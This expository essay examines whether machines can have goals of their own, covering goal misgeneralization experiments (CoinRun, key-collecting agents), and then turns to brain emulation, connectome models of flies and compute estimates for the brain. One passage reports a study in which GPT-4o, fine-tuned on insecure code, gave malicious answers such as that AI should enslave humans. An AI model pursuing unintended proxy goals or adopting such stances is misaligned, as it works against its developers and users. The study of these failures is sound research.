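Turing considered the objection that a machine's rules cannot change, because they must already specify how it will react to anything that happens. He replied that the rules for learning stay fixed, while the rules the machine learns are temporary. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in place while the laws under it change. The programmer writes only the fixed rules. The machine's teacher may be able to predict its behaviour to some extent, but will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

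Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions may not fit a machine that learns most of what it knows. Samuel chose what his checkers program could consider, and learning adjusted the weights, whereas training sets every connection strength in a large artificial neural network.

The claim that a machine only does what it was built to do is also ambiguous. It may mean that everything a machine does results from what its makers did, which is true but compatible with any behaviour, including behaviour the makers have forbidden. It could instead mean that the makers chose everything the machine does. That would be reassuring, but whether it is true of trained machines depends on what training does.

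### Whether only organisms have goals

Some biologists also deny that machines have goals, but their argument doesn't rely on Samuel's claim about instructions. In a 2022 paper on the limits of AGI, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that goals depend on how an organism is organised. A bacterium's enzymes help to build its membrane, the membrane holds the enzymes together, and both depend on a metabolism that they make possible. The bacterium must keep producing and repairing its own parts or it will die. Its goals come from this need, which makes some things good or bad for it whatever any observer thinks. In their view, a computer does not make its own parts and nothing is good or bad for it in this way, so any goals it has come from people.

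Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also argue that organisms find uses for things that nobody could have listed in advance. An engine block, for example, can serve as a paperweight or crack a coconut. They say a program is confined to the possibilities its makers defined. Jaeger has since developed the argument in a paper that describes AI as "algorithmic mimicry".

The argument about self-maintenance explains why it makes sense to talk about what a bacterium needs but not about what a rock needs. However, it gives only one way goals can arise, and showing that there is no other would take a further argument. It also does not rule out a machine that repairs and powers itself, which Walter attempted in a very small way with his tortoises. The argument about new uses looks weaker than it did in 2022, because language models readily generate odd uses for household objects. A defender can reply that the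 models are recombining what people have written.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, reach a similar conclusion from their view that no computer can model a mind. They hold that machines will never have a will because a computer can emulate only what somebody can model mathematically, and nobody can model a will that way. They were replying to Anders Søgaard, who had imagined a machine that used a radio and a camera to learn what words refer to. They objected that he had assumed the machine had a will that motivated it to understand the world.

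Landgrebe and Smith state their claim about the will in one sentence and refer to their book for the argument. The claim seems to assume that a will could enter a machine only if someone had first modelled it. But they also describe trained networks as "implicit" mathematics, which comes from feeding data into a machine and not from a mathematician's thinking. If training can produce abilities that nobody modelled beforehand, they need another reason to think that it could not produce a will.

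Other writers define goals by what a system does. In 1943 Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later argued that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. For example, the best way to predict a chess computer's next move is usually to assume it wants to win and ask what a good player would do.

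An obvious objection is that this makes goals too cheap, since someone could predict a river's course by saying that it wants to reach the sea. One answer is to attribute a goal only if doing so explains the behaviour better than a simple mechanism would. Laurent Orseau and two colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in 2018, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it. For any path τ that a system takes, they compare two probabilities:

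*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*), summed over possible goals *R*

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) × η(*d*), summed over possible devices *d*

A device is a fixed rule that determines the system's move from what is in front of it. Each η is the weight the observer gives to a goal or a device before seeing the system's path. The system counts as an agent, meaning that it is pursuing a goal, if its path is more likely to have come from a goal than from a device.

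Langosco and colleagues tried this on paths across a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading directly to the goal, and the same probability for a path leading directly to where the goal used to be. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was only 0.067. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so the results show only that the definition gives sensible answers in clear cases. They also say that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger settings.

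Jaeger could answer that a test like this detects only the appearance of a goal. Whether a machine can have ends of its own therefore depends partly on which definition one accepts. But whether it can act without authorisation or keep itself running depends only on its behaviour. If a machine keeps working towards something its makers don't want, it will be just as hard for them to stop under either definition.

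### How training can produce an aim nobody chose

In reinforcement learning, a network acts, a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the connection strengths to make rewarded actions more likely. The calculation uses only the network's behaviour and the rewards it earned, not the aim the developers had in mind.

Suppose the developers want the network to pursue *R*, but a different aim, *R*′, would earn the same reward in every training episode:

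*R*(τ) = *R*′(τ) for every training episode τ

The adjustments are then the same whichever aim the developers intended, so no amount of training on these episodes can teach the network to prefer *R* to *R*′. Which aim it learns depends on which is easier for that kind of network to pick up. Turing pointed out in 1950 that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. If every one of them fits both aims, the pupil learns nothing about which aim the teacher meant.

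Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases in which a system keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. They say this can happen only if training is varied enough to produce skills that work in new surroundings, and if some substitute goal matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee it. Langosco and colleagues think both are common, and expect networks to favour substitutes that are simpler or bring more frequent rewards. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love.

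Wiener's advice to choose the right purpose would not prevent goal misgeneralisation. The owner of the bottle factory asked for the wrong thing, but developers may reward exactly what they want and still get a machine that pursues something else.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well programs cope with levels they weren't trained on. The character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. Only the coin earns a reward. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

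Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 levels of a video game for 200 million time steps. In every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the network on levels with the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The network still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and the network had learned to go right.

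*CoinRun* (2023) reports that when the experiment was repeated, the network collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. This is weak evidence that the network was seeking the coin, because a character that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of the levels. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

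The network had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. Across 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases in which the character reached the wall, the actor sent it straight through and on to the right.

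Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with Samuel's argument. They rewarded a network for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The network still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. Samuel would have called collecting keys a subsidiary intention, derived from the programmer's intention to open chests. But the network kept collecting keys when extra ones no longer helped it open chests.

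"Aim" may be too strong a word for any of this. The CoinRun network converts a picture of the screen into a move, and the experiment did not show that it plans, so "go right" may be closer to a habit. The researchers had also set out to demonstrate this kind of failure, so the result was largely foreseen.

The problem was also easy to fix. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make a network go for coins anywhere. *CoinRun* also describes a network that kept learning in the test levels without any rewards, and turned back for coins it had passed. But the people who varied the coin's position already knew which two aims to separate, and developers who don't know this would not know what to vary.

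In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to requests for code with code that contains security flaws, without mentioning them. The examples were only about programming, but after the training, about a fifth of the model's answers to a selected set of questions on other subjects were malicious or alarming, such as that AI should enslave humans. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

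The code alone cannot explain the difference. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly write bad code. It gave answers rather than taking actions, and most of the answers were still harmless, so they are weak evidence of a stable aim. They are better evidence that training on one subject can change a model's behaviour far outside that subject, in a direction its developers did not choose.

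### Imitating the part that learns

In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the neocortex and the cerebellum, and a steering system, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering system supplies drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for other people's approval, and it sends signals from which the learning system learns what is worth doing.

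A machine with only the learning system would still have drives, so it might not be harmless. Burck suggested something closer to the opposite in 1964, when he wrote that nobody may want to give a machine people's irrelevant emotions and immoral drives. But a learning system of this kind needs some signal to make one action more likely than another. Developers who leave out the steering system have to replace it, probably with something much simpler, such as a score, a profit figure or a user's approval. The machine would then have a few crude drives, without the sympathy and shame that restrain most people.

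Byrnes describes two ways to deal with this. In what he calls controlled AGI, developers try to design the rewards so that the machine does what they want. They would have to avoid both asking for the wrong thing, as in the bottle factory, and training a different aim from the one they rewarded, as in CoinRun. In social-instinct AGI, they would try to reproduce the drives behind human kindness. Nobody understands human instincts well enough to do this, and if it worked, the machine might well have goals of its own, as people do.

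The psychologist Ulric Neisser had a similar concern in 1964. According to Burck, Neisser thought that human activity serves many motives at once, whereas a program works only on its assigned problem. If machines really thought as people do, Neisser said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He warned against letting machines make social and military decisions but did not predict that they would disobey anyone. Still, his point makes a machine's lack of will less reassuring than Samuel found it, because a person's other motives often stop them from pursuing one goal too far.

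Language models do not fit Byrnes's picture well. Nobody gave them a steering system, but they learn from text people wrote, so they pick up some of the ways people express sympathy and restraint. It is uncertain whether these habits would survive much further training for some other reward.

### Not knowing how it works

Samuel thought that people would have to understand thinking better before they could build an artificial brain, and that their control over it would increase with their understanding. This is reasonable if they have to design the machine part by part, because they would then know how it worked by the time they had built it.

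Samuel's argument from the brain's complexity relies on the fact that a brain is hard to copy without knowing its wiring. Training removes that safeguard. Not knowing how a network will work does not delay developers much, because they can train it anyway. They may still not know how it works when it is finished, which would make it hard to direct, and the difficulty of copying a brain gives no protection against that.

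The CoinRun network took only about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor, and the researchers could inspect every connection in it. They mapped which parts of the screen most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they could not tell from the maps alone whether the coin mattered. They found out what the network was doing by moving the coin, and they thought of that test because they already suspected that the network might have learned to go right. The developers of a network that runs a company would have to guess what else its training might have taught it and devise a test for each possibility.

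## How far the copying of brains has come

In 1960, when Samuel dismissed copying a brain as highly unlikely, nobody had mapped the complete nervous system of any animal. Biologists have since mapped a worm's and a fly's, so researchers can now check whether knowing the wiring is enough to build a working copy.

### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of human brain

To make a connectome, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and software traces every neuron from one slice to the next. The software sometimes breaks a neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one, so people have to check the results.

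Biologists published the first connectome in 1986. It showed the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report, give most of these figures for what had followed by 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
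| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete maps of two adults | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny regions, in hospital patients |

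The mapped piece of mouse cortex has about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly, and 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly. Max Schons, who led the work on the report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that mapping slows down so much at this point because a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check one fly neuron but 40 hours or more to check a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. At 40 hours each, the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.4 million people.

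Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a program that Schons says cuts this human work about eightyfold. That would still leave some 17,500 years of work, but other methods may reduce it further. Researchers can soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to twenty times its normal size, which lets them trace neurons with ordinary light microscopes. They can also label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so neighbouring cells appear in different colours. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that the checking for a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years and a few hundred million dollars at most could be enough.

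The human sample comes from the temporal cortex and contains about 16,000 neurons, of which researchers had fully checked 104 when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. The sceptic's premise (3), that the wiring is not known well enough to reproduce, is therefore false for worms and flies, but human wiring is still very far from being known that well.

### Recording a brain at work

A connectome comes from dead tissue, so researchers have to record neurons in a living animal to find out what they do. Nobody has yet recorded an entire brain neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as complete if it follows at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

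Researchers usually record brain activity by altering an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when they are active, and then filming them. Most of these films run at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. The worm is hard to film because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that no software can follow. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm that is held still, and less than a third of those in a worm that crawls freely.

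Critics of emulation often point out that four decades after the worm's wiring became known, nobody has fully simulated it, although models in simulated bodies do reproduce some of its basic behaviour. Schons replies that modellers lack measurements of how the worm's neurons respond to their inputs, and that computing power was never the obstacle, since a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The missing measurements explain the delay, but the critics still have a point, because the wiring diagram alone was not enough even for 300 neurons.

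The gap is much wider for larger brains. Researchers can now film a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 measurements a second from each neuron. For a human brain, that is

86 billion × 200 = 17.2 trillion measurements a second

or 860,000 times as many. In the 1980s researchers managed about 1,000 a second, so the rate has grown roughly twelvefold per decade. If that continued, they would reach the human figure in about 55 years. It may not continue, because light does not penetrate far into a large brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Schons expects modellers of large brains to rely on working out what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, a method he calls speculative.

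### How the fly's wiring became a model

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of a fly's brain into a program. They replaced each neuron with a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total reaches a threshold first. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, reused the model and give its equations:

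*τ*ₘ × d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*

*τ*ₛ × d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage and *v*₀ is its resting value, −52 millivolts. The input from other neurons, *g*, fades with a time constant *τ*ₛ of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant *τ*ₘ of 20 milliseconds. If *v* passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes *g* in each neuron it reaches by

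± *n* × 0.275 millivolts

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two cells in the connectome. The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software predicts which it does by identifying its neurotransmitter from the microscope images.

Because *g* fades before the voltage can catch up, the voltage rises by only about 16% of any sudden jump in *g*. A resting neuron is 7 millivolts short of its threshold, so to fire it with a single burst takes

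7 ÷ (0.16 × 0.275) ≈ 160

excitatory synapses, all active at once.

Shiu and colleagues took most of these numbers from earlier models and recordings. They adjusted only the 0.275, setting it so that sugar would activate the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Changing it by 30% made little difference. They then stimulated the model's taste and touch neurons and noted which others fired. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions.

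This is the best evidence so far that wiring matters more than many neuroscientists might have guessed. The model had only one adjustable number, which left little room to fit it to the answers in advance. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a taste or a touch. Most of the virtual brain was inactive during these tests, and Schons points out that the model did not fly, sing, socialise or learn.

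### The Eon fly

In March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks around a sandpit, stops to clean itself when dust collects on it, and eats slices of banana. Points of light in the shape of a fly's brain flicker beside it. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

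Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the parts fitted together. The brain was Shiu's model. Shiu was on the team and also co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, which discloses that he owns part of Eon. The body was NeuroMechFly, a detailed physical simulation that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a real fly.

The program alternated between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, the program stimulated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One set the forward speed, two set the steering, and others started grooming or feeding. Ready-made controllers in the body turned these commands into movements. The connectome influenced when the fly walked and which way it turned, but controllers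 that had learned to imitate walking flies moved its six legs.

Eon compared the command neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict what the car will do without simulating the engine. The design works for the same reason, but it leaves out the equivalent of the engine, which an emulation is supposed to copy.

In the same post, Eon acknowledged that its staff had chosen by hand how strongly each command affected the body, and that they had used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain. The visual activity in the video was "somewhat decorative" and had little effect on behaviour. The virtual fly could not flee from a threat, and the model largely left out hunger, hormones and learning. Eon wrote that the results did not prove that structure alone could produce all of a fly's behaviour.

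The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, rejected the claim of an upload in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argued that the body model produced most of the behavior, since a controller that can already produce walking will turn almost any signal into plausible steps. The body might have looked just as much like a fly if random numbers or another animal's brain had driven it. The sandpit also offered only one sensible action at a time, so the video could not show that the brain model had made a choice. The flickering lights came from a separate model of the visual system, which its makers had trained on a task and which did not represent any particular fly.

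The Carboncopies Foundation also objected to judging an emulation by whether it reaches the food, rather than by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is mostly inactive. An upload would also need the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual fly, which Eon's model did not have.

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* added that three rules would have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The makers of NeuroMechFly had already published similar behaviour without any connectome. Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in degrees. The essay replied that, by that standard, Shiu's model would have been a partial upload before Eon used it, as would any model that uses some real anatomy.

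The critics showed that nobody could tell from the video whether the connectome contributed anything. The obvious check is to scramble the connectome and see whether the fly behaves any differently, but Eon's account does not include one. The demonstration does support the case for functional imitation, because nobody had copied its most lifelike feature, the walking, from a nervous system.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues made the critics' point with an experiment. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how they used a network based on a worm's connectome to control a fly's body. They trained a decoder to translate the network's activity into movements like those of real flies, and the body walked like a fly. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot have supplied the gait.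 The same doubt applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which built the fly's own connectome into a controller and trained it to move the body. Because of that training, it is hard to say how much of the controller's skill came from the wiring.

### Brain and nerve cord together

Eon's fly also lacked a nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into movements. In June 2026, *Nature* published a connectome that joins the brain and nerve cord of a single female fly. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports the main finding, that the neurons controlling a part of the body are influenced most by sensory neurons in the same part and only weakly by the brain regions associated with cognition. Rachel Wilson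 of Harvard, one of the researchers, thinks that these local loops drive most actions, which would mean that Eon left out much of what moves a fly.

Minnick and colleagues ran this larger connectome with Shiu's settings and no training. They first tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, using criteria for success they had written down in advance. They also repeated the tests on a network in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. Seven of the 15 pathways passed, including one in which sugar activated the proboscis and a bitter taste suppressed that response. A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least 2% of the synapses on its target.

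The model failed to reproduce the fly's escape jump. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the jump by exciting a motor neuron, but the connectome shows only eight synapses between the two cells on one side of the body and five on the other. In the model, eight synapses raise the motor neuron's voltage by about a third of a millivolt, and it needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. In living flies, gap junctions also join the two cells and let current flow directly between them, but the connectome does not record these junctions. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection equivalent to 208 synapses by hand, the motor neuron fired every time the giant fibre did.

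They then put the network into the NeuroMechFly body and had it search for 32 odour sources behind various walls. It reached 95% of them, while a network whose neurons had shuffled partners reached 18%. They concluded that navigation needs the real wiring.

In a later preprint, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and came to a different conclusion. A rule that Minnick and colleagues had written by hand compared the odour on the fly's two sides and turned the fly. The network supplied one number to this rule, the "valence", which said how attractive the odour was. Muñoz Arias counted how many of the 32 sources each version reached, first with the network's own valence and then with the valence fixed at 1:

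| Network | Own valence | Valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Centre for learning about smells removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With the rule switched off, the fly with the real wiring reached only 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. The navigation came from the rule, and shuffling the wiring mattered only because it changed one number. The rebuild was not exact, since it filled gaps in the published description and scored well below the original. But Minnick and colleagues had found much the same when they fixed the valence in some of their own tests, and they said they had not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

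Muñoz Arias also tested what wiring can do without such rules, using this female fly and a male whose brain and nerve cord others had mapped. Both extended the proboscis in response to sugar. When a leg joint was pushed, the leg pushed back. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests in which he replaced the simulated muscles with different motors or artificial muscles. A dark disc growing on one side, like an approaching predator, triggered a take-off signal in the male but not in the female.

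Neither connectome could hold the body up. The simulated flies could not walk on six legs, and in the air they tipped over within about a quarter of a second. They walked and flew only after Muñoz Arias added engineered controllers, through which the connectome could then make them turn or speed up.

These are preprints, and the details are fragile. At the same rate of sugar stimulation, Minnick and colleagues got about 2 spikes a second from the female's proboscis neuron, while Muñoz Arias got about 20 with the same equations and a differently processed version of the same map. Still, the results suggest that a sceptic about copying could go further than premise (3), because even known wiring has not yet produced a fly that walks. They also count against premise (2), that a builder must reproduce the wiring, because the controllers that did produce walking contained no connectome.

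### What a human copy would need

The price of mapping a neuron has fallen a long way. A short summary of the project, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), puts it at about $16,000 for the worm in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030. For 86 billion neurons, that gives

- 86 billion × $16,000 ≈ $1.4 quadrillion
- 86 billion × $1 = $86 billion

The larger figure is more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year, and the smaller is well under half the cost of the Apollo programme in today's money.

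The projection of $1 per neuron by 2030 is optimistic. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, so the price has halved about every five years since 1986. To meet the projection, it would have to halve about every nine months. Larger neurons cost more, and for rodents the checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost $86 trillion. The projection therefore depends on software taking over nearly all the checking, which many experts expect.

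Storing the images is also a problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 points, or 10^15. A human brain takes up 1 million to 1.5 million cubic millimetres, so at one byte per point its images would fill more than 10^21 bytes, or a billion one-terabyte drives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1 to 1.4 times 10^21 bytes. Compression can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128.

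Running the finished model would take less storage but very fast hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory and about 10^19 calculations a second. Schons translates this into some 20,000 graphics processors, which would still run slowly because they would spend most of their time moving data around. These estimates assume very simple model neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of at least five layers to match one cortical cell, so a faithful copy might need far more. (How much computing it takes to match what a brain does, without copying it, is a separate question.)

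In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took some ten hours to compute. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, five to ten times too few by Schons's estimate. The simulation shows that computers are close to the necessary size, but it was not a copy of anyone's brain.

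Schons guesses that a first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years after that. It would be a generic brain, assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories. He also warns that modellers may find they need hundreds of chemical labels for each neuron instead of a few, a setback that would fit Allen and Greaves's idea of a complexity brake.

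### What is missing besides the wiring

The most basic missing information is the strength of each synapse. Shiu and colleagues had to rely on the number of synapses between two neurons. When Muñoz Arias left every connection in place and shuffled only the synapse counts among each neuron's outputs, the proboscis neuron nearly stopped responding to sugar. If rough counts matter that much, true strengths probably matter too. Researchers have measured how signals spread from neuron to neuron in the worm, and the results differ from predictions based on its anatomy.

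Connectomes also leave out chemical signals. A hungry fly and a well-fed fly can have the same connections but react differently to sugar, because hormones and other chemicals change how their neurons respond. The neurotransmitter listed for each cell is only a prediction and can be wrong. In a model of the female fly's brain, Minnick and colleagues found that one cell that should dampen the response to smells was exciting other neurons instead. Treating certain synapses as full strength caused a larger error, in which any odour activated 68% of the main cells in the centre for learning about smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly.

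That error spoiled an attempt to add learning. A connectome shows the brain at one moment, so Minnick and colleagues wrote a rule that weakened certain synapses when the virtual fly received a punishment signal. Before training, all 20 flies went to the odour, and afterwards none did. But punishing them without any odour had the same effect, because the cells were active whether or not there was anything to smell. The flies learned to connect the punishment with the odour only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

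The remaining gap is in simulating the body, and it makes the other gaps harder to diagnose. Muñoz Arias's simulated fly stops spinning in the air much sooner than a real one does, so its failure to fly may be partly due to its simulated body rather than its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open which of all these details an emulation needs.

To show that wiring alone is enough to emulate a brain, researchers would have to set every connection in a model from the map alone and link the model to a realistic body, with no trained or hand-written controller in between. The model would have to walk, recover from a push and cope with situations that researchers had not used to adjust it, while a version with scrambled wiring would have to fail in the same body. The model's neurons would also have to fire as the living animal's did. If it passed only after researchers added measured synapse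 strengths or hormones, wiring alone would not be enough, but emulation would still be possible. A successful emulation would challenge the view that machines cannot have goals of their own, because it would seek food for much the same internal reasons as the animal.

Data for part of this test may come from a young zebrafish. After hundreds of attempts, researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. They expected to finish its connectome in 2026. Modellers could then predict the larva's brain activity from its wiring and compare the prediction with the recording.

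## What machines can do without the brain's wiring

A controller without a connectome can make a virtual fly walk, but a sceptic could still argue that harder human abilities, such as mathematics, programming and research, require the brain's wiring. Whether that is plausible depends partly on how much computing those abilities need, but mostly on what machines without copied wiring can already do.

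### How much computing the brain's tasks need

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) summarised his attempt to find a computing speed sufficient for any cognitive task a human brain can perform. He used four methods and counted floating-point operations, each a single addition, multiplication or similar step on a pair of numbers.

The method he trusts most starts from the signals between neurons. He took the brain to have about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and thought that a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. The number of signals that reach synapses each second is then between

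10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13

and

10^15 × 1 = 10^15

Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Working out when each neuron fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 operations per neuron per second, gives the same range. He thought learning would plausibly fit within that range too. He also thought the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, were unlikely to add much, because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to performing tasks.

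His second method takes a job that part of the brain does and a machine can roughly do, and scales up. An image-recognition network of the time needed about 10^9 operations per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10^10 operations a second to keep up. Carlsmith guessed that truly matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and that the job occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity:

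10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15

10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10^16

He admitted that these guesses were "very made-up". A similar calculation from the retina gave anything from 10^12 to 10^20.

The third method uses a law of physics, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

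20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second

Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they calculate, so an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could not exceed about that many operations a second. The brain may not calculate in that way, so this is not a strict upper limit on what matching it would take. The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. It gave figures from 10^14 or less up to 3 × 10^17, which Carlsmith had not checked.

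He concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10%. Other estimates vary far more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published figures from 10^12 to 10^28. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 but notes that the question "has no canonical answer".

### A gap of 10,000 times

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating every neuron and synapse would take about 10^19 operations a second, 10,000 times Carlsmith's figure. Kurzweil estimated a similar gap in 2005. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he thought that 10^16 calculations a second would match what the brain's regions do, and that 10^19 would emulate them in full.

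It is tempting to conclude that a builder who ignores the wiring can skip 99.99% of the work. But the two figures count different things. Zanichelli and colleagues' simulation updates every neuron and synapse at each tick of a clock, whether or not anything has happened there, while Carlsmith counted only the moments when a signal arrives. Suppose a brain has 10^14 synapses, each receives one signal a second, and each update takes 10 operations. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives takes

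10^14 × 1 × 10 = 10^15 operations a second

and updating it every tenth of a millisecond takes

10^14 × 10,000 × 10 = 10^19 operations a second

Both programs contain the same wiring, so much of the gap may come from how the computation is counted. The gap is also no larger than the uncertainty, since Carlsmith's main range alone spans a factor of 10,000. He noted that if each neuron needed a network as large as the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained, the total could be about 10^21, which is more than the supposedly detailed simulation would need.

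Carlsmith's figure also doesn't show that a machine could do without the wiring. His main method estimates the computing power needed to run a simplified model of the brain's cells, and someone would still have to connect the cells correctly. The figure does suggest that speed is no longer the obstacle. In 2020, ten graphics processors at about $10,000 each could together perform up to 10^15 operations a second. In theory, the 100,000 newer chips in Colossus, a computing cluster built by the AI company xAI, can perform more than 10^20. That is enough to meet either estimate, although memory and the connections between chips would slow a real simulation down.

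Training a network takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image network that used about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, points out that he did not estimate how much computing it would take to train a machine to match a brain.
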